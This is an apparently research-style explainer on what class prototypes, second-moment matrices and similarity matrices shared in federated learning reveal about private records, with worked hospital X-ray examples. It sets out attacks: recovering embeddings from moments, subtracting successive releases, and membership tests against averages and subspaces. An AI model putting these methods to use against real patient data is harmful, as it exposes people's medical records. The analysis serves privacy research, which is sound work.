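# What embeddings, class prototypes and Gram matrices reveal about private data in federated learning

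## What federated nodes send and what an attacker can try to learn

Federated learning lets several parties train one machine learning model together. As *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) defines it, a central server coordinates the work, each participant keeps its raw data, and participants send only narrow updates meant for immediate aggregation. The term dates from 2016 and at first referred mainly to mobile phones. Participants can also be organisations, such as hospitals, typically between 2 and 100 of them. A participant is called a node or, in many papers, a client.

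Suppose five hospitals want a shared model that tells pneumonia from healthy lungs on chest X-rays. In the basic method, federated averaging, a server sends every hospital the same model. Each hospital trains it for a while on its own X-rays, which never leave the hospital, and returns the changed weights. The server averages the weights, and the cycle repeats.

Averaging is harder when hospitals differ. *Divide, Conquer and Unite* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes how differences in scanning protocols, staining methods and patient populations shift the features a model extracts, so that the same anatomy looks different from site to site. A hospital with modest hardware may also run a smaller network, and networks of different designs have no matching weights to average. *Federated learning for unpaired multimodal data* (Eklund, 2026) addresses an even harder case, in which one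 node has only images and another has only text or genetic data.

The nodes then need an alignment signal, a message that lets each node compare where its model places pneumonia with where the others place it. The signal comes from patients' records, or from a model trained on them, so it may reveal something about those records. Federated learning alone does not prevent this. Avent and colleagues point out that someone who knows a model before and after a node's update can sometimes infer a training example. Eklund rates embeddings and prototypes as "leaky" and Gram matrices as "private". Testing that claim requires specifying which Gram matrix is meant, because the term can refer to several things.

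### The signals, worked out for three patients

A network that classifies images usually has two parts. The encoder turns an image into a list of d numbers, its embedding, and a last layer turns the embedding into a diagnosis. In practice d is often 512. For a small example, suppose d = 2 and a hospital holds only three X-rays. The encoder gives the two pneumonia patients the embeddings (1, 2) and (3, 2), and the healthy patient (2, 0). Stacking these embeddings as rows gives a table Z with n = 3 rows and d = 2 columns.

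A **prototype** is the average embedding of one class at one node. For pneumonia it is (2, 2). For the healthy class it is (2, 0), which is the embedding of the node's only healthy patient.

The **second-moment matrix**, ZᵀZ, has an entry for every pair of features, calculated by multiplying the two features for each patient and adding up the products. Feature 1 with itself gives 1 + 9 + 4 = 14, feature 2 with itself gives 4 + 4 + 0 = 8, and the two together give 2 + 6 + 0 = 8. The rows are (14, 8) and (8, 8). The matrix stays 2 by 2 however many patients the hospital has. Anyone who also knows n and the mean embedding, here (2, 4/3), can work out the covariance, which describes how the features vary around their means. Here the variances are 1 and 4/3, and the covariance is zero.

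The **similarity matrix**, ZZᵀ, instead has an entry for every pair of patients, so it grows with the number of patients. Each entry is the inner product of two patients' embeddings, calculated by multiplying them feature by feature and adding the results. The rows here are (5, 7, 2), (7, 13, 6) and (2, 6, 4), and the diagonal holds each embedding's squared length. Some methods divide by the lengths, which turns the inner products into cosines. The two pneumonia patients then have a similarity of 0.87, while the healthy patient has a similarity of 0.45 with the first and 0.83 with the second.

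An **anchor similarity matrix** contains the cosine similarities between embeddings of public images that every node runs through its own model. Suppose one hospital's encoder maps three public X-rays to (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 2). The cosines are 0.71 between the first and second, 0 between the first and third, and 0.71 between the second and third. A second hospital's encoder has learned the same two features in the opposite order, so it maps the X-rays to (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 0). The embeddings differ, but the matrix is identical. Similarities can also be compared when the two encoders produce embeddings with different numbers of dimensions. *Architecture Agnostic Federated Learning for Neural Networks* (2022) used this property to compare nodes with different models on one common set of instances. The matrix contains no patient embeddings, so patient records affect it only through the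 encoder's weights, which were trained on those records.

These methods use centered kernel alignment (CKA) to reduce two similarity matrices to a single score. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) gives a version that removes the row and column averages from each matrix, treats each matrix as one long list of numbers, and takes the cosine between the two lists. The score runs from 0 to 1, and the two hospitals above would score 1. A node can pull its model towards the others by adding "one minus CKA" to the loss it minimises in training.

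### Three methods and what they send

In *FedProto* (Tan, Long and colleagues, 2021), each node computes a prototype for every class it holds and uploads it to the server. The server averages the prototypes for each class, giving more weight to nodes with more records of that class, and returns these global prototypes. Each node then trains to minimise its classification error plus λ times the distance between its own prototypes and the global ones, where λ sets the strength of the pull towards the global prototypes. Nodes never send weights or gradients, so they can run different models, provided the embeddings have the same length. The messages are also small. On the MNIST set of handwritten digits, each class prototype has 50 numbers, while the model has 21,500 parameters.

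Tan and colleagues argue that this protects privacy because averaging is irreversible and because an attacker cannot reconstruct raw data from prototypes without the local models. The first reason fails for the healthy patient above, because averaging a single record's embedding leaves it unchanged. According to *FedDP-PALD* (2026), which adds noise to prototypes before releasing them, compactness alone gives no formal protection. The second reason applies only to attackers without the local models.

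CreamFL, from Yu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Federated Learning via Contrastive Representation Ensemble*, sends embeddings of public data. The server and the nodes share a public set of 50,000 images with captions. A round goes as follows:

1. The server sends the nodes its own embeddings of the public set.
2. Each node trains on its private data. At the same time it pulls its embedding of a public image towards the server's embedding of the matching caption, away from other captions, and towards the server's embedding of that same image. Nodes that hold text do the reverse.
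3. Each node embeds the public set with its updated model and uploads the result, at 512 numbers per item. For the images alone that makes 25.6 million numbers.
4. The server combines the uploads, with more weight on image embeddings that lie close to their own caption and far from the rest, and trains a larger model to reproduce the combination.

The private models stay on the nodes. The experiments used 35 nodes, with ten taking part in each round. Some nodes had only images, some had only text, and some had both. As with anchor similarities, private records affect what the server receives only through their effect on the encoder, but here the server receives the embeddings themselves.

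In FedCGS, from *Capture Global Feature Statistics for One-Shot Federated Learning* (Guan, Zhou and Gu, 2025), every node uses the same pretrained encoder and never changes it. Each node makes a single upload containing the sum of the embeddings in each class, the number of records in each class, and the second-moment matrix of all its embeddings. The example hospital would send the sums (4, 4) and (2, 0), the counts 2 and 1, and the matrix with rows (14, 8) and (8, 8). The server adds up all nodes' uploads, derives the class means and a covariance, and computes a classifier from them by formula, with no training. With ten classes and 512 features, an upload contains 267,274 numbers, compared with 11.2 million for a full ResNet18 (a common image network). Dividing a class sum by its count gives a prototype, so a server that sees one node's upload in the clear has everything a FedProto server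 has, plus the second-moment matrix.

### One name for three objects

A Gram matrix is a table of inner products between the vectors in some set. The term is ambiguous here because the vectors can be the columns or the rows of Z, and the samples can be private or public. Guan and colleagues do not call their matrix a Gram matrix, though writers on regression and on image style transfer routinely use the name for that kind of table. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* uses the name for the samples-by-samples table, and so does *FedCKA* (2026), a method in which each node compares its updated model with the previous global one to decide which layers to share. Eklund uses it for cosines between public anchor samples.

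| What the entries compare | Over which samples | Size | In the example | Does it leave the node? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features with features | Private | d by d | (14, 8), (8, 8) | Yes, in the method of Guan and colleagues |
| Samples with samples | Private | n by n | (5, 7, 2), (7, 13, 6), (2, 6, 4) | *FedCKA* computes matrices of this form at the node and sends only model layers |
| Samples with samples | Public anchors | Number of anchors, squared | (1, 0.71, 0), (0.71, 1, 0.71), (0, 0.71, 1) | Yes, in the proposal of Eklund |

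The matrices in the first two rows are built from the embeddings of every private record, but those in the third row use none of these embeddings. An argument that the third row is safe therefore doesn't show that the other two are, and an attack on the second row may not work on the third.

### Who the attacker is, and whether they have the encoder

The attacker in this literature is usually the party that runs the server. *Threats to Federated Learning* (2020) distinguishes semi-honest attackers, who follow the protocol and try to learn what they can from it, from malicious ones, who depart from it at will. A semi-honest server is also called "honest but curious". A malicious server can send a node a model designed to make the node's reply reveal more, as *Attribute Inference Attacks for Federated Regression Tasks* (2024) describes.

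The attacker could also be another node, and how much it sees depends on the method. In FedProto, a hospital receives only class prototypes averaged over the hospitals that hold each class. In ProtoFSSL, from *Federated Semi-Supervised Learning with Prototypical Networks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2022), the server picks helper nodes from the previous round and sends their individual prototypes and the shared model to the nodes now training. One hospital would then hold another hospital's class averages and an encoder close to the one that produced them. The attacker may also be an outsider. *Taming Noise-Induced Prototype Degradation for Privacy-Preserving Personalized Federated Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker who reads uploaded prototypes, either as a semi-honest server or as an external eavesdropper.

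| Attacker | What they see | Do they have the encoder? |
|---|---|---|
| Curious server | All nodes' messages in all rounds, unless cryptography hides them | Yes in FedCGS, and wherever nodes upload their weights. Not directly in FedProto or CreamFL |
| Malicious server | The same, plus the replies to messages it has altered | The same. Where the server distributes the model, it can choose the encoder |
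| Another node | What the server sends in the rounds the node joins | Always its own. Something close to another node's if they share a model, as in ProtoFSSL |
| Eavesdropper | The messages on the connection they tap | If the encoder is public, or if its weights cross that connection |

The last column matters because the standard way to turn an embedding back into an image is trial and error. The attacker starts from a meaningless image, runs it through the encoder, compares the result with the target, adjusts the image to bring the two closer, and repeats. Without an encoder, the attacker can't test these guesses. The second argument of Tan and colleagues therefore has some force in their own setting, where the local models are not shared, but none in FedCGS, whose encoder anyone can download, and little in ProtoFSSL. Other cases fall in between. In one of the FedProto experiments, the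 nodes started from a publicly available ResNet18 and trained it further, so an attacker could at least start from the same model. In Eklund's proposal, the nodes send low-rank updates, which are compact changes to the weights of a shared model, alongside the anchor similarities. The server therefore holds most of each node's encoder, but not the local adapter that feeds data into it.

With only a handful of hospitals, the server also knows which one sent each message. Avent and colleagues note that in settings of this size, every node has an identity and may take part in many rounds. An attacker who waits can therefore collect many related messages from the same source.

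### What the attacker wants, and how researchers score success

**Reconstruction**, or inversion, is the attempt to recover an input, such as an X-ray, from what the node shared. **Membership inference** is the attempt to tell whether a record the attacker already has was in the node's data. In the version that Wang and colleagues test, the attacker embeds the record and measures its distance to the prototype. Against the pneumonia prototype (2, 2), a record at (3, 2) lies at distance 1 and one at (6, 5) at distance 5, so the attacker would guess that the first was in the node's pneumonia class and that the patient had therefore been diagnosed with pneumonia.

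The attacker may also want the **class counts**, the number of records a hospital holds for each disease. FedCGS uploads them directly. Guan and colleagues acknowledge that this can leak label information and propose hiding each node's counts cryptographically. FedProto's weighted average also requires the server to know the counts. Even the list of classes for which a node sends prototypes shows which diseases it has seen. Counts reveal little about any one patient in a large class, but a good deal about a patient who is the only one in their class.

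Three measures of reconstruction recur in the experiments, all of which compare the recovered image with the original.

- **PSNR**, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, starts from the average squared error per pixel and puts it on a logarithmic scale in decibels: PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(peak² / error), where "peak" is the largest possible pixel value. With pixels between 0 and 1, an error of 0.01 gives 20 decibels and an error of 0.001 gives 30. Higher means a closer copy.
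- **SSIM**, the structural similarity index, compares brightness, contrast and local pattern in small patches. Identical images score 1.
- **LPIPS**, learned perceptual image patch similarity, runs both images through a trained network and measures how far apart its internal features lie. It is a distance, so lower means more alike.

PSNR can understate how much a recovered image reveals, because shifting a perfect copy by a few pixels may lower the score sharply even though anyone could still recognise the picture. None of the three metrics measures whether the recovered image would identify the patient.

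The most common score for membership inference is **AUC**, the chance that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5. Because AUC averages over everyone, it can stay close to 0.5 even when an attack seriously compromises the privacy of a few people. For example, an attack that recognises 5% of members with certainty and guesses about the rest has an AUC of only 0.525. Researchers therefore also report the **true positive rate at 1% false positives**, which is the share of members the attack identifies when its threshold is set to misclassify only 1% of non-members as members. The attack in the example scores about 6% on this measure, compared with 1% for guessing.

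### Differential privacy

All these scores describe particular attacks, and a better attack may come along. Differential privacy is a guarantee that holds against any attack. It requires the node, or whoever releases the data, to add randomness, and it limits how much one record can change the probability of anything that comes out. Formally, a randomised procedure A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and every set S of possible outputs,

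Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

When ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.72, so an outcome that has a 10% chance without a given patient's X-ray can have at most about a 27% chance with it, plus δ. δ is a small allowance for failure, set to 10⁻⁵ in the experiments of Wang and colleagues. Smaller values of ε and δ give more protection, and if both were zero, the output could not depend on the X-ray.

The amount of noise needed depends on the **sensitivity** of the statistic, which is the most that changing one record can change it. Embeddings have no natural maximum length, so a node first scales down any that exceed a chosen bound. This limits how far replacing one record can move a class average, and the limit is smaller for larger classes. If the node adds the noise before it sends anything, the guarantee also holds against the server. Papers often call this local differential privacy.

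Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that lets the server see only the sum of the nodes' messages, so the server cannot read any one hospital's upload. The server still gets the exact sum, and secure aggregation does not limit what that sum reveals.

The protection that a stated ε gives depends on what "differ in one record" means and on which messages the guarantee covers. Avent and colleagues prefer a stricter version for federated learning, in which D and D′ differ by all the records of one node. This suits phones, because each belongs to one person. Among five hospitals, it would mean hiding a fifth of the participants, so the weaker version, which protects one record, is the more natural choice. However, a patient with several scans then gets less protection than ε suggests. In *FedDP-PALD*, the guarantee covers the released prototype means but not the model updates that the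 nodes exchange beforehand, so an attacker who can read those updates can bypass it.

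## Mathematical analysis of class averages and second-moment matrices

Two arguments recur in defence of sharing statistics instead of records. The first, made in the FedProto paper and repeated by Kim and colleagues for ProtoFSSL, is that averaging is irreversible. The second is a similar argument for second-order statistics, made by Turazza, Picone and Mamei (2026) in *The Gaussian-Head OFL Family*. Their method, GH-OFL, extends FedCGS and also needs only one upload, but in some variants nodes send a separate second-moment matrix for every class. They argue that the upload does not identify individual examples because infinitely many datasets share the same low-order moments.

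Both statements are true, and neither rules out leakage.

### Solving for the embeddings

The average of n embeddings, each with d numbers, gives d equations in n × d unknowns, so with two or more records there are infinitely many solutions. The example hospital's pneumonia prototype, (2, 2), fits patients at (1, 2) and (3, 2) as well as patients at (0, 0) and (4, 4). Only a class with one record, like the healthy class, has a single solution. Kim and colleagues concede that attackers can sometimes invert a network's activations. They suggest that a node with very few labelled samples of a class could withhold that prototype, which they expect to do no harm because such a prototype is unreliable anyway. But in their own CIFAR-10 and SVHN experiments, each node has only five labelled images per class, so nodes would have no prototypes to share unless the cut-off allowed classes with five samples.

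Second moments narrow the set of embeddings consistent with a given sum, but they don't always determine the embeddings. For example, with one feature and three patient records, the values 0, 3, 3 and the values 1, 1, 4 both sum to 6, and their squares both sum to 18. In general, if Z is a table of n records, one per row, the tables with the same sum and second-moment matrix are those of the form QZ, where Q is an n-by-n rotation or reflection that leaves the vector of n ones unchanged. For three or more records, there are infinitely many such Q. For two records, Q can only keep their order or swap them, so the moments determine both embeddings up to order.

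The example hospital shows how far this goes. A server that sees its FedCGS upload, which includes the second-moment matrix with rows (14, 8) and (8, 8), can proceed as follows:

1. The healthy class has one record, so its embedding is (2, 0). That patient contributes a 4 to the top left entry of the matrix and nothing elsewhere. Subtracting it leaves (10, 8) and (8, 8), the second-moment matrix of the two pneumonia patients.
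2. If the two patients had identical embeddings, each would be at (2, 2), and together they would give a matrix of all eights. The excess over that is (2, 0) and (0, 0).
3. For two records, the excess is half the table of products of their difference with itself. The difference is therefore (2, 0) or (−2, 0).
4. Placing the patients half that difference either side of their mean gives (1, 2) and (3, 2), whichever sign is right.

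This hospital's upload contains all three embeddings. The server can't solve the equations this way for larger classes. However, the GH-OFL variant that sends a second-moment matrix per class exposes every class of two. It is also the variant with the strongest case on accuracy. On CIFAR-100-C, a set of deliberately corrupted images, it reached 64.3%, while the other variants reached between 25% and 40%. Turazza and colleagues warn that moments can leak information when classes are tiny or when nodes send a matrix per class, and they advise dropping or merging small classes.

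For three or more records, the ambiguity remains as long as the attacker knows nothing else. Knowing which values a record can take may remove it, and experiments described later recover whole patient tables exactly. More importantly, an attacker who already has a patient's X-ray does not need to reconstruct it and instead wants to know whether the patient was in the data, which is a much easier question. *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data* (Dwork, Smith and colleagues, 2017) notes that such membership tests, which this literature calls tracing, succeed in some settings where reconstruction is provably impossible.

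Turazza and colleagues conclude from the data processing inequality that moments leak no more than the model updates of federated averaging. Under this inequality, nothing computed from a message can reveal more than the message itself. The inequality would support their conclusion if the server could compute the moments from the model updates, but in general the server cannot.

### Subtracting one average from another

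Suppose the example hospital admits a third pneumonia patient and its prototype moves from (2, 2) to (3, 3). The class sum has gone from 2 × (2, 2) = (4, 4) to 3 × (3, 3) = (9, 9), so the new patient's embedding is (5, 5). In general, if p is the average over n records and p′ is the average after one more record joins, the new embedding is (n + 1)p′ − np. A large class does not protect the new record. Rounding errors grow only slowly with n, and with ordinary 32-bit numbers the error at n = 800 is at most about one part in ten thousand.

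The same subtraction works on second-moment matrices. If one patient joins between the two releases, the difference between the matrices is the outer product of the new embedding with itself, which determines the embedding up to its sign. If k patients join, the attacker obtains the sums over those k patients alone. For example, a hospital with 5,000 records that adds ten has effectively published an average over those ten.

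The subtraction requires an unchanged encoder. In ProtoFSSL, each node retrains the encoder in every round, so the existing patients' embeddings also move, and the formula multiplies their average movement by n. This usually hides the new patient's embedding. FedCGS and GH-OFL freeze the encoder, which leaves them exposed to the subtraction. Turazza and colleagues count it as an advantage that their protocol reveals a single snapshot, so an observer has no sequence of updates to follow. That is true of one run, but a hospital that repeats the exercise next year with the same encoder supplies a second snapshot to compare with the first.

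### Tracing a record in a single average

An attacker with only one release can still test a record they hold. Suppose the attacker knows the mean and the spread of every feature in the general population of the class, and has rescaled the features so that each has mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose also that the features are independent and Gaussian. A node releases m averages p₁, …, pₘ over n records. The attacker embeds the candidate, which gives y₁, …, yₘ, and computes the score

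T = y₁p₁ + y₂p₂ + … + yₘpₘ.

If the candidate is not a member, the released averages are independent of y, and T is zero on average. Each p has variance 1/n, so T has variance (y₁² + … + yₘ²)/n. The squares average 1, so this variance is about m/n and the standard deviation is about √(m/n).

If the candidate is a member, every average contains y/n, the candidate's own share. Multiplying by y and adding up gives (y₁² + … + yₘ²)/n, or about m/n. A member's score is therefore higher by m/n on average, with nearly the same spread. Measured in standard deviations, the gap is

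(m/n) / √(m/n) = √(m/n).

A random member's score minus a random non-member's is roughly normal with mean m/n and variance 2m/n, so the AUC is Φ(√(m/(2n))), where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. At a 1% false positive rate, the attacker identifies a fraction Φ(√(m/n) − 2.33) of the members.

With 512 features and 800 records, averaging shrinks each person's contribution, so each feature shifts the score by only 1/800 on average. But these shifts are all in the same direction, so they add up to 0.64, compared with a standard deviation of 0.8.

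Once the attacker divides a second-moment matrix by n, its entries are also averages, in this case of products of features. The matrix is symmetric, so it has d(d + 1)/2 distinct entries, or 131,328 when d = 512. For independent Gaussian features, the products of different pairs are uncorrelated. The variance calculation requires only this, so the same formula applies with m = 131,328.

| Records averaged | AUC, prototype | Members found at 1% false positives | AUC, second-moment matrix | Members found at 1% false positives |
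|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | above 0.99 | over 99% | 1 (exact test, below) | all |
| 100 | 0.95 | 47% | 1 (exact test, below) | all |
| 800 | 0.71 | 6% | above 0.99 | over 99% |
| 5,000 | 0.59 | 2% | above 0.99 | about 99% |
| 50,000 | 0.53 | 1% | 0.87 | 24% |

The relevant number of records is the size of the class at the node for a prototype, and the total number of records at the node for a second-moment matrix over all classes. Under these idealised conditions, a prototype over 5,000 patients reveals little about a typical patient, while a second-moment matrix over the same 5,000 is enough to identify nearly all of them.

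How well a membership test works depends heavily on the score it uses. Wang and colleagues use distance to the prototype. The squared distance includes the candidate's own squared length, which varies between patients for reasons unrelated to membership. In the same idealised setting with 800 records, the distance test has an AUC of 0.51, compared with 0.71 for the score T. With 20 records, the distance test has an AUC of 0.87, while T exceeds 0.99. If a distance test does no better than guessing, that is therefore only weak evidence that the prototype is safe.

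### Agreement with the tracing literature

Azize and Basu (2024), in *How Much Does Each Datapoint Leak Your Privacy?*, derive the best possible test for the average of n records with independent features, without assuming that the features are Gaussian. Real embeddings often violate that assumption. Turazza and colleagues measured an average absolute skewness of 1.69 in ResNet-18 embeddings of CIFAR-10 images, compared with zero for Gaussian features.

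Azize and Basu find that, as n and d grow in proportion, the distribution of the optimal score becomes normal, with mean −m\*/2 for non-members, mean +m\*/2 for members and variance m\* for both. Here m\* is 1/n times the candidate's squared distance from the population mean, with each feature measured in units of its own standard deviation. The two means are therefore √m\* standard deviations apart. The squared distance averages d over candidates, so m\* averages d/n, which gives the formula above. On simulated binary data with 1,000 records and 5,000 features, the theoretical curves closely matched the measured trade-off between hits and false alarms.

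Because m\* is specific to each candidate, an unusual patient is easier to trace than a typical one. With 800 records and 512 features, the AUC is 0.87 for a patient whose squared distance from the mean is four times the typical value, compared with 0.71 for a typical patient. In a hospital, such an unusual patient may well have a rare condition.

Azize and Basu also consider an attacker who has only a record similar to the target, such as another X-ray of the same patient. The gap is then multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings, measured from the population mean in rescaled features. With 100 records and a cosine of 0.8, the AUC falls from 0.95 to 0.90.

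So far the attacker has known the population exactly, as in *A Primer on Private Statistics* (2020). *Robust Traceability from Trace Amounts* (Dwork, Smith and colleagues, 2015) considers an attacker who has only the released averages, the candidate's record and a single reference record from the same population. The attacker computes the score T for both records, without centring anything, and declares the candidate a member if its score exceeds the reference's by √(8d ln(1/δ)), where δ is the permitted false positive rate. This works even when the released averages are substantially distorted, but it needs on the order of n² features because the attacker can't subtract an unknown population mean. The random part of the score then has size √d instead of √(d/n), and the gap of d/n exceeds it only when d is larger than n². Ignoring constants, a 512-number prototype would be traceable this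 way only up to about 23 records, and a second-moment matrix up to about 360.

Dwork and colleagues report from earlier work that, when the averages are exact and the reference sample is about as large as the dataset, a number of features of order n is necessary and sufficient. This matches the √(m/n) scaling. An attacker in federated learning often has such a sample, since anyone with the encoder can embed public X-rays.

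However, the limit on false positives that Dwork and colleagues prove assumes that the candidate and the reference sample are independent draws from the same distribution. If a hospital's scanner shifts its embeddings and the reference X-rays come from elsewhere, every patient scanned at that hospital will tend to score high, whether or not the hospital used their record for training. The attack then detects where a patient was scanned, which may also be sensitive depending on the hospital, rather than whether their record was in the training data.

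### Correlated features

Real features are correlated. One feature of a chest X-ray encoder may respond to fluid at the base of the lung and another to a blurred diaphragm, and the two will tend to rise together. The second feature's average then adds little evidence to the first's. In the extreme case, all 512 features are copies of one, so the node has released a single average 512 times, m is 1, and the AUC at n = 20 falls to 0.56.

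For the score T, the cases in between follow from the variances λ₁, λ₂, … of the embeddings along their principal directions. Repeating the derivation gives the same formula, with m replaced by

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

The effective number of directions equals 512 when all directions vary equally and approaches 1 when one direction dominates. If the variance were spread evenly over 50 directions, a number chosen only for illustration, the AUC for a prototype would be 0.87 at n = 20, 0.57 at n = 800 and 0.53 at n = 5,000. The AUC for a second-moment matrix would fall more, because the number of averages in the matrix grows roughly with the square of the number of directions. That count would drop from 131,328 to 1,275, and the AUC at n = 5,000 would drop from above 0.99 to 0.64.

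An attacker who knows or can estimate the covariance of the embeddings can recover some of this loss. The optimal test rescales the embeddings by the inverse of their covariance, which undoes the correlations. Azize and Basu call this a covariance attack in *Some Targets Are Harder to Identify than Others*, the published version of their paper, and find that it improves on the plain product score. For Gaussian embeddings, an attacker with exact averages and the exact covariance would recover all 512 directions, unless some features are exact combinations of others. In practice, the rescaling magnifies the directions in which the embeddings hardly vary, where rounding and small errors in the estimated covariance do the most damage. The figures in the table are therefore the top of the range for a typical record, and experiments are needed to show how close a real attack comes. FedCGS and GH-OFL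 make the attack easier in one respect, because the upload itself provides an estimate of the covariance.

### Fewer records than features

When a node holds fewer records than the encoder has features, its second-moment matrix permits a test that needs no statistics. If a direction v is perpendicular to every embedding in Z, then Zv = 0, so ZᵀZv = 0. Conversely, if ZᵀZv = 0, then vᵀZᵀZv = 0. This is the squared length of Zv, so Zv = 0 and v is perpendicular to every embedding. The attacker can therefore compute the span of the members' embeddings from the matrix, as the subspace perpendicular to all the directions that the matrix sends to zero.

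The attacker tests a candidate by measuring how much of its embedding lies outside this subspace. That amount is zero for a member and would be zero for a non-member only by coincidence.

With 30 records and 512 features, the members' embeddings span a subspace of at most 30 dimensions. If the features are independent and vary equally, an outsider's embedding has on average 482/512, or 94%, of its squared length outside this subspace, with a standard deviation of about 1.5 percentage points, while a member's has none. The attacker can therefore tell members from outsiders without a reference sample or knowledge of the population. The attacker can also infer the number of records, which normally equals the rank of the second-moment matrix.

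This also limits the moment-matching argument for a small node. Infinitely many sets of 30 embeddings have the same second-moment matrix, but all of them lie in the same 30-dimensional subspace, so an embedding outside that subspace cannot belong to any of them.

Correlation weakens the test less than it weakens the score T. If most of the variation lies in a few dozen directions, the embeddings of 30 members will cover much of it, and an outsider's embedding may have only a few per cent of its squared length outside their span. That is still distinguishable from zero if the numbers are precise enough. The test fails if the encoder confines all embeddings to a subspace that the members already fill, for instance because many features are always zero. The embedding of another X-ray of a member's chest will not lie exactly in the members' span, but it can be no farther from the span than from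 the member's original embedding.

Rounding the matrix entries has little effect on how well the members' subspace can be recovered. In the equal-variance case, the 30 directions that the members span have eigenvalues between about 290 and 790, and the other 482 have eigenvalues of zero. Rounding every entry to two decimals raises the zeros to at most about 0.13. Rounding to whole numbers raises them to about 13, still far below 290, and a member would have well under 1% of its squared length outside the estimated subspace. With strongly correlated features, the smallest of the 30 eigenvalues may be small enough for coarse rounding to hide its direction.

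**Random projection** is an option in GH-OFL. Every node multiplies its embeddings by the same public random matrix, which reduces them from 512 numbers to k, and computes its sums from the results. An attacker can project the candidate's embedding with the same matrix, so the subspace test works whenever n is below k. At k = 128, an outsider still has about 77% of its squared length outside the members' subspace if there are 30 records. With 200 records, the members fill the whole space and the test can no longer separate members from outsiders. The attacker can still use the score T, but with k(k + 1)/2 averages instead of 131,328. For a matrix over 5,000 records, this lowers the idealised AUC to 0.97 at k = 256 and 0.82 at k = 128. Accuracy also falls. On CIFAR-100, Turazza and colleagues report 58.4% at k = 512, 56.1% at 256 and 53.2% at 128, but their smaller versions also left out some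 of the statistics, so projection does not account for the whole loss.

**Pooling over nodes** under secure aggregation makes n the total number of records across all nodes. Five hospitals with 30 records each have 150 records, and an outsider's embedding still has about 71% of its squared length outside their joint subspace. The attacker learns that a patient was at one of the five hospitals, but not which. With 20 such hospitals, there are 600 records, more than the 512 features, so the exact test no longer works. The score T still works, with an idealised AUC above 0.99 on the pooled matrix. For prototypes, pooling five hospitals with 20 cases each lowers the AUC from above 0.99 to 0.95.

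Pooling doesn't reduce GH-OFL's accuracy, because its classifier depends only on the totals, which Turazza and colleagues show are the same however the records are divided among nodes. But if one hospital drops out between two runs, and the other hospitals' records and the encoder stay the same, subtracting the second run's totals from the first's gives that hospital's upload.

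## Mathematical analysis of similarity matrices over private samples

The similarity matrix ZZᵀ has a separate row for each patient, unlike a second-moment matrix. A node that sent ZZᵀ would reveal all its embeddings to the server, up to one unknown rotation shared by all patients.

### Recovery up to a rotation

Let Q be a d-by-d rotation or reflection, so that QQᵀ is the identity matrix. Applying Q to every embedding changes the table from Z to ZQ but leaves the similarity matrix the same, because ZQQᵀZᵀ = ZZᵀ. The server therefore cannot distinguish Z from ZQ from the similarity matrix alone. This is the only ambiguity, because any two tables with d columns and the same similarity matrix differ only by such a Q.

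The server can find one of these tables with a standard calculation. It writes the matrix as UΛUᵀ, where the columns of U are the eigenvectors and Λ holds the eigenvalues. It then keeps the d largest eigenvalues and multiplies each one's eigenvector by the square root of the eigenvalue. Row i of the result is patient i's embedding, up to a rotation. This rotation mixes only features, so each row still belongs to one patient, whereas the n-by-n rotation that second moments leave undetermined mixes patients with one another.

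A matrix of cosines also loses the lengths, so (1, 2) and (2, 4) become indistinguishable. This may not protect much, because an attacker could assign a typical length to every patient's embedding. In *Latent Space Translation via Inverse Relative Projection*, Maiorca, Moschella and colleagues (2024) measured the lengths of CIFAR-100 embeddings in several pretrained encoders and found that each encoder's lengths clustered around one value, with few outliers.

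### An example with three vectors

Suppose three patients have embeddings of length 1 at angles of 0, 60 and 90 degrees. Each entry of the similarity matrix is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, so its rows are (1, 0.5, 0), (0.5, 1, 0.87) and (0, 0.87, 1).

An attacker who sees only this matrix can put the first patient anywhere on the circle, say at 20 degrees. The second must then lie 60 degrees away, at 80 or −40. The third lies 90 degrees from the first and 30 from the second, so it is at 110 if the second is at 80, and at −70 if the second is at −40. The attacker now knows the triangle's exact shape and size, but not its orientation or which of its two mirror images is correct.

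Suppose the attacker learns that the first patient's true angle is 0 degrees and the second's is 60. Rotating the first solution back by 20 degrees gives 0, 60 and 90, which matches both known angles. Rotating the mirrored solution to put the first patient at 0 gives 0, −60 and −90, so it must also be reflected, which again puts the third patient at 90 degrees. If the attacker knew only the first patient's angle, the third patient could be at either 90 or −90 degrees.

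The attacker can also find the third embedding, (a, b), without the factorisation. Its similarity of 0 to the first patient's embedding, (1, 0), gives a = 0. Its similarity of 0.87 to the second patient's, (0.5, 0.87), gives 0.5a + 0.87b = 0.87, so b = 1.

### Attackers who know some of the records

With more features, the attacker puts the embeddings of k known patients into a table K, one per row. For an unknown patient with embedding x, the released matrix contains the list g of that patient's similarities to the known ones, so

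Kx = g.

If K has d linearly independent rows, this system has one solution, and the attacker can solve it for every other patient in the matrix. If the matrix contains cosine similarities, the solution gives each embedding's direction but not its length.

Data-mining researchers studied this problem long before federated learning. An organisation would multiply all its records by one secret rotation and publish the result, because this preserves the exact results of methods that depend only on distances, such as clustering. Liu, Giannella and Kargupta (2006) showed in *An Attacker's View of Distance Preserving Maps for Privacy Preserving Data Mining* that an attacker can undo the rotation exactly with d independent known records matched to their published versions. The attack in *Disclosure Risks of Distance Preserving Data Transformations* (Turgay, Pedersen and colleagues, 2008) needs only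 the matrix of pairwise distances and d + 1 known records, one more because distances don't fix the origin. These distances can be computed from a similarity matrix, since the squared distance between two patients is the sum of their diagonal entries minus twice their similarity.

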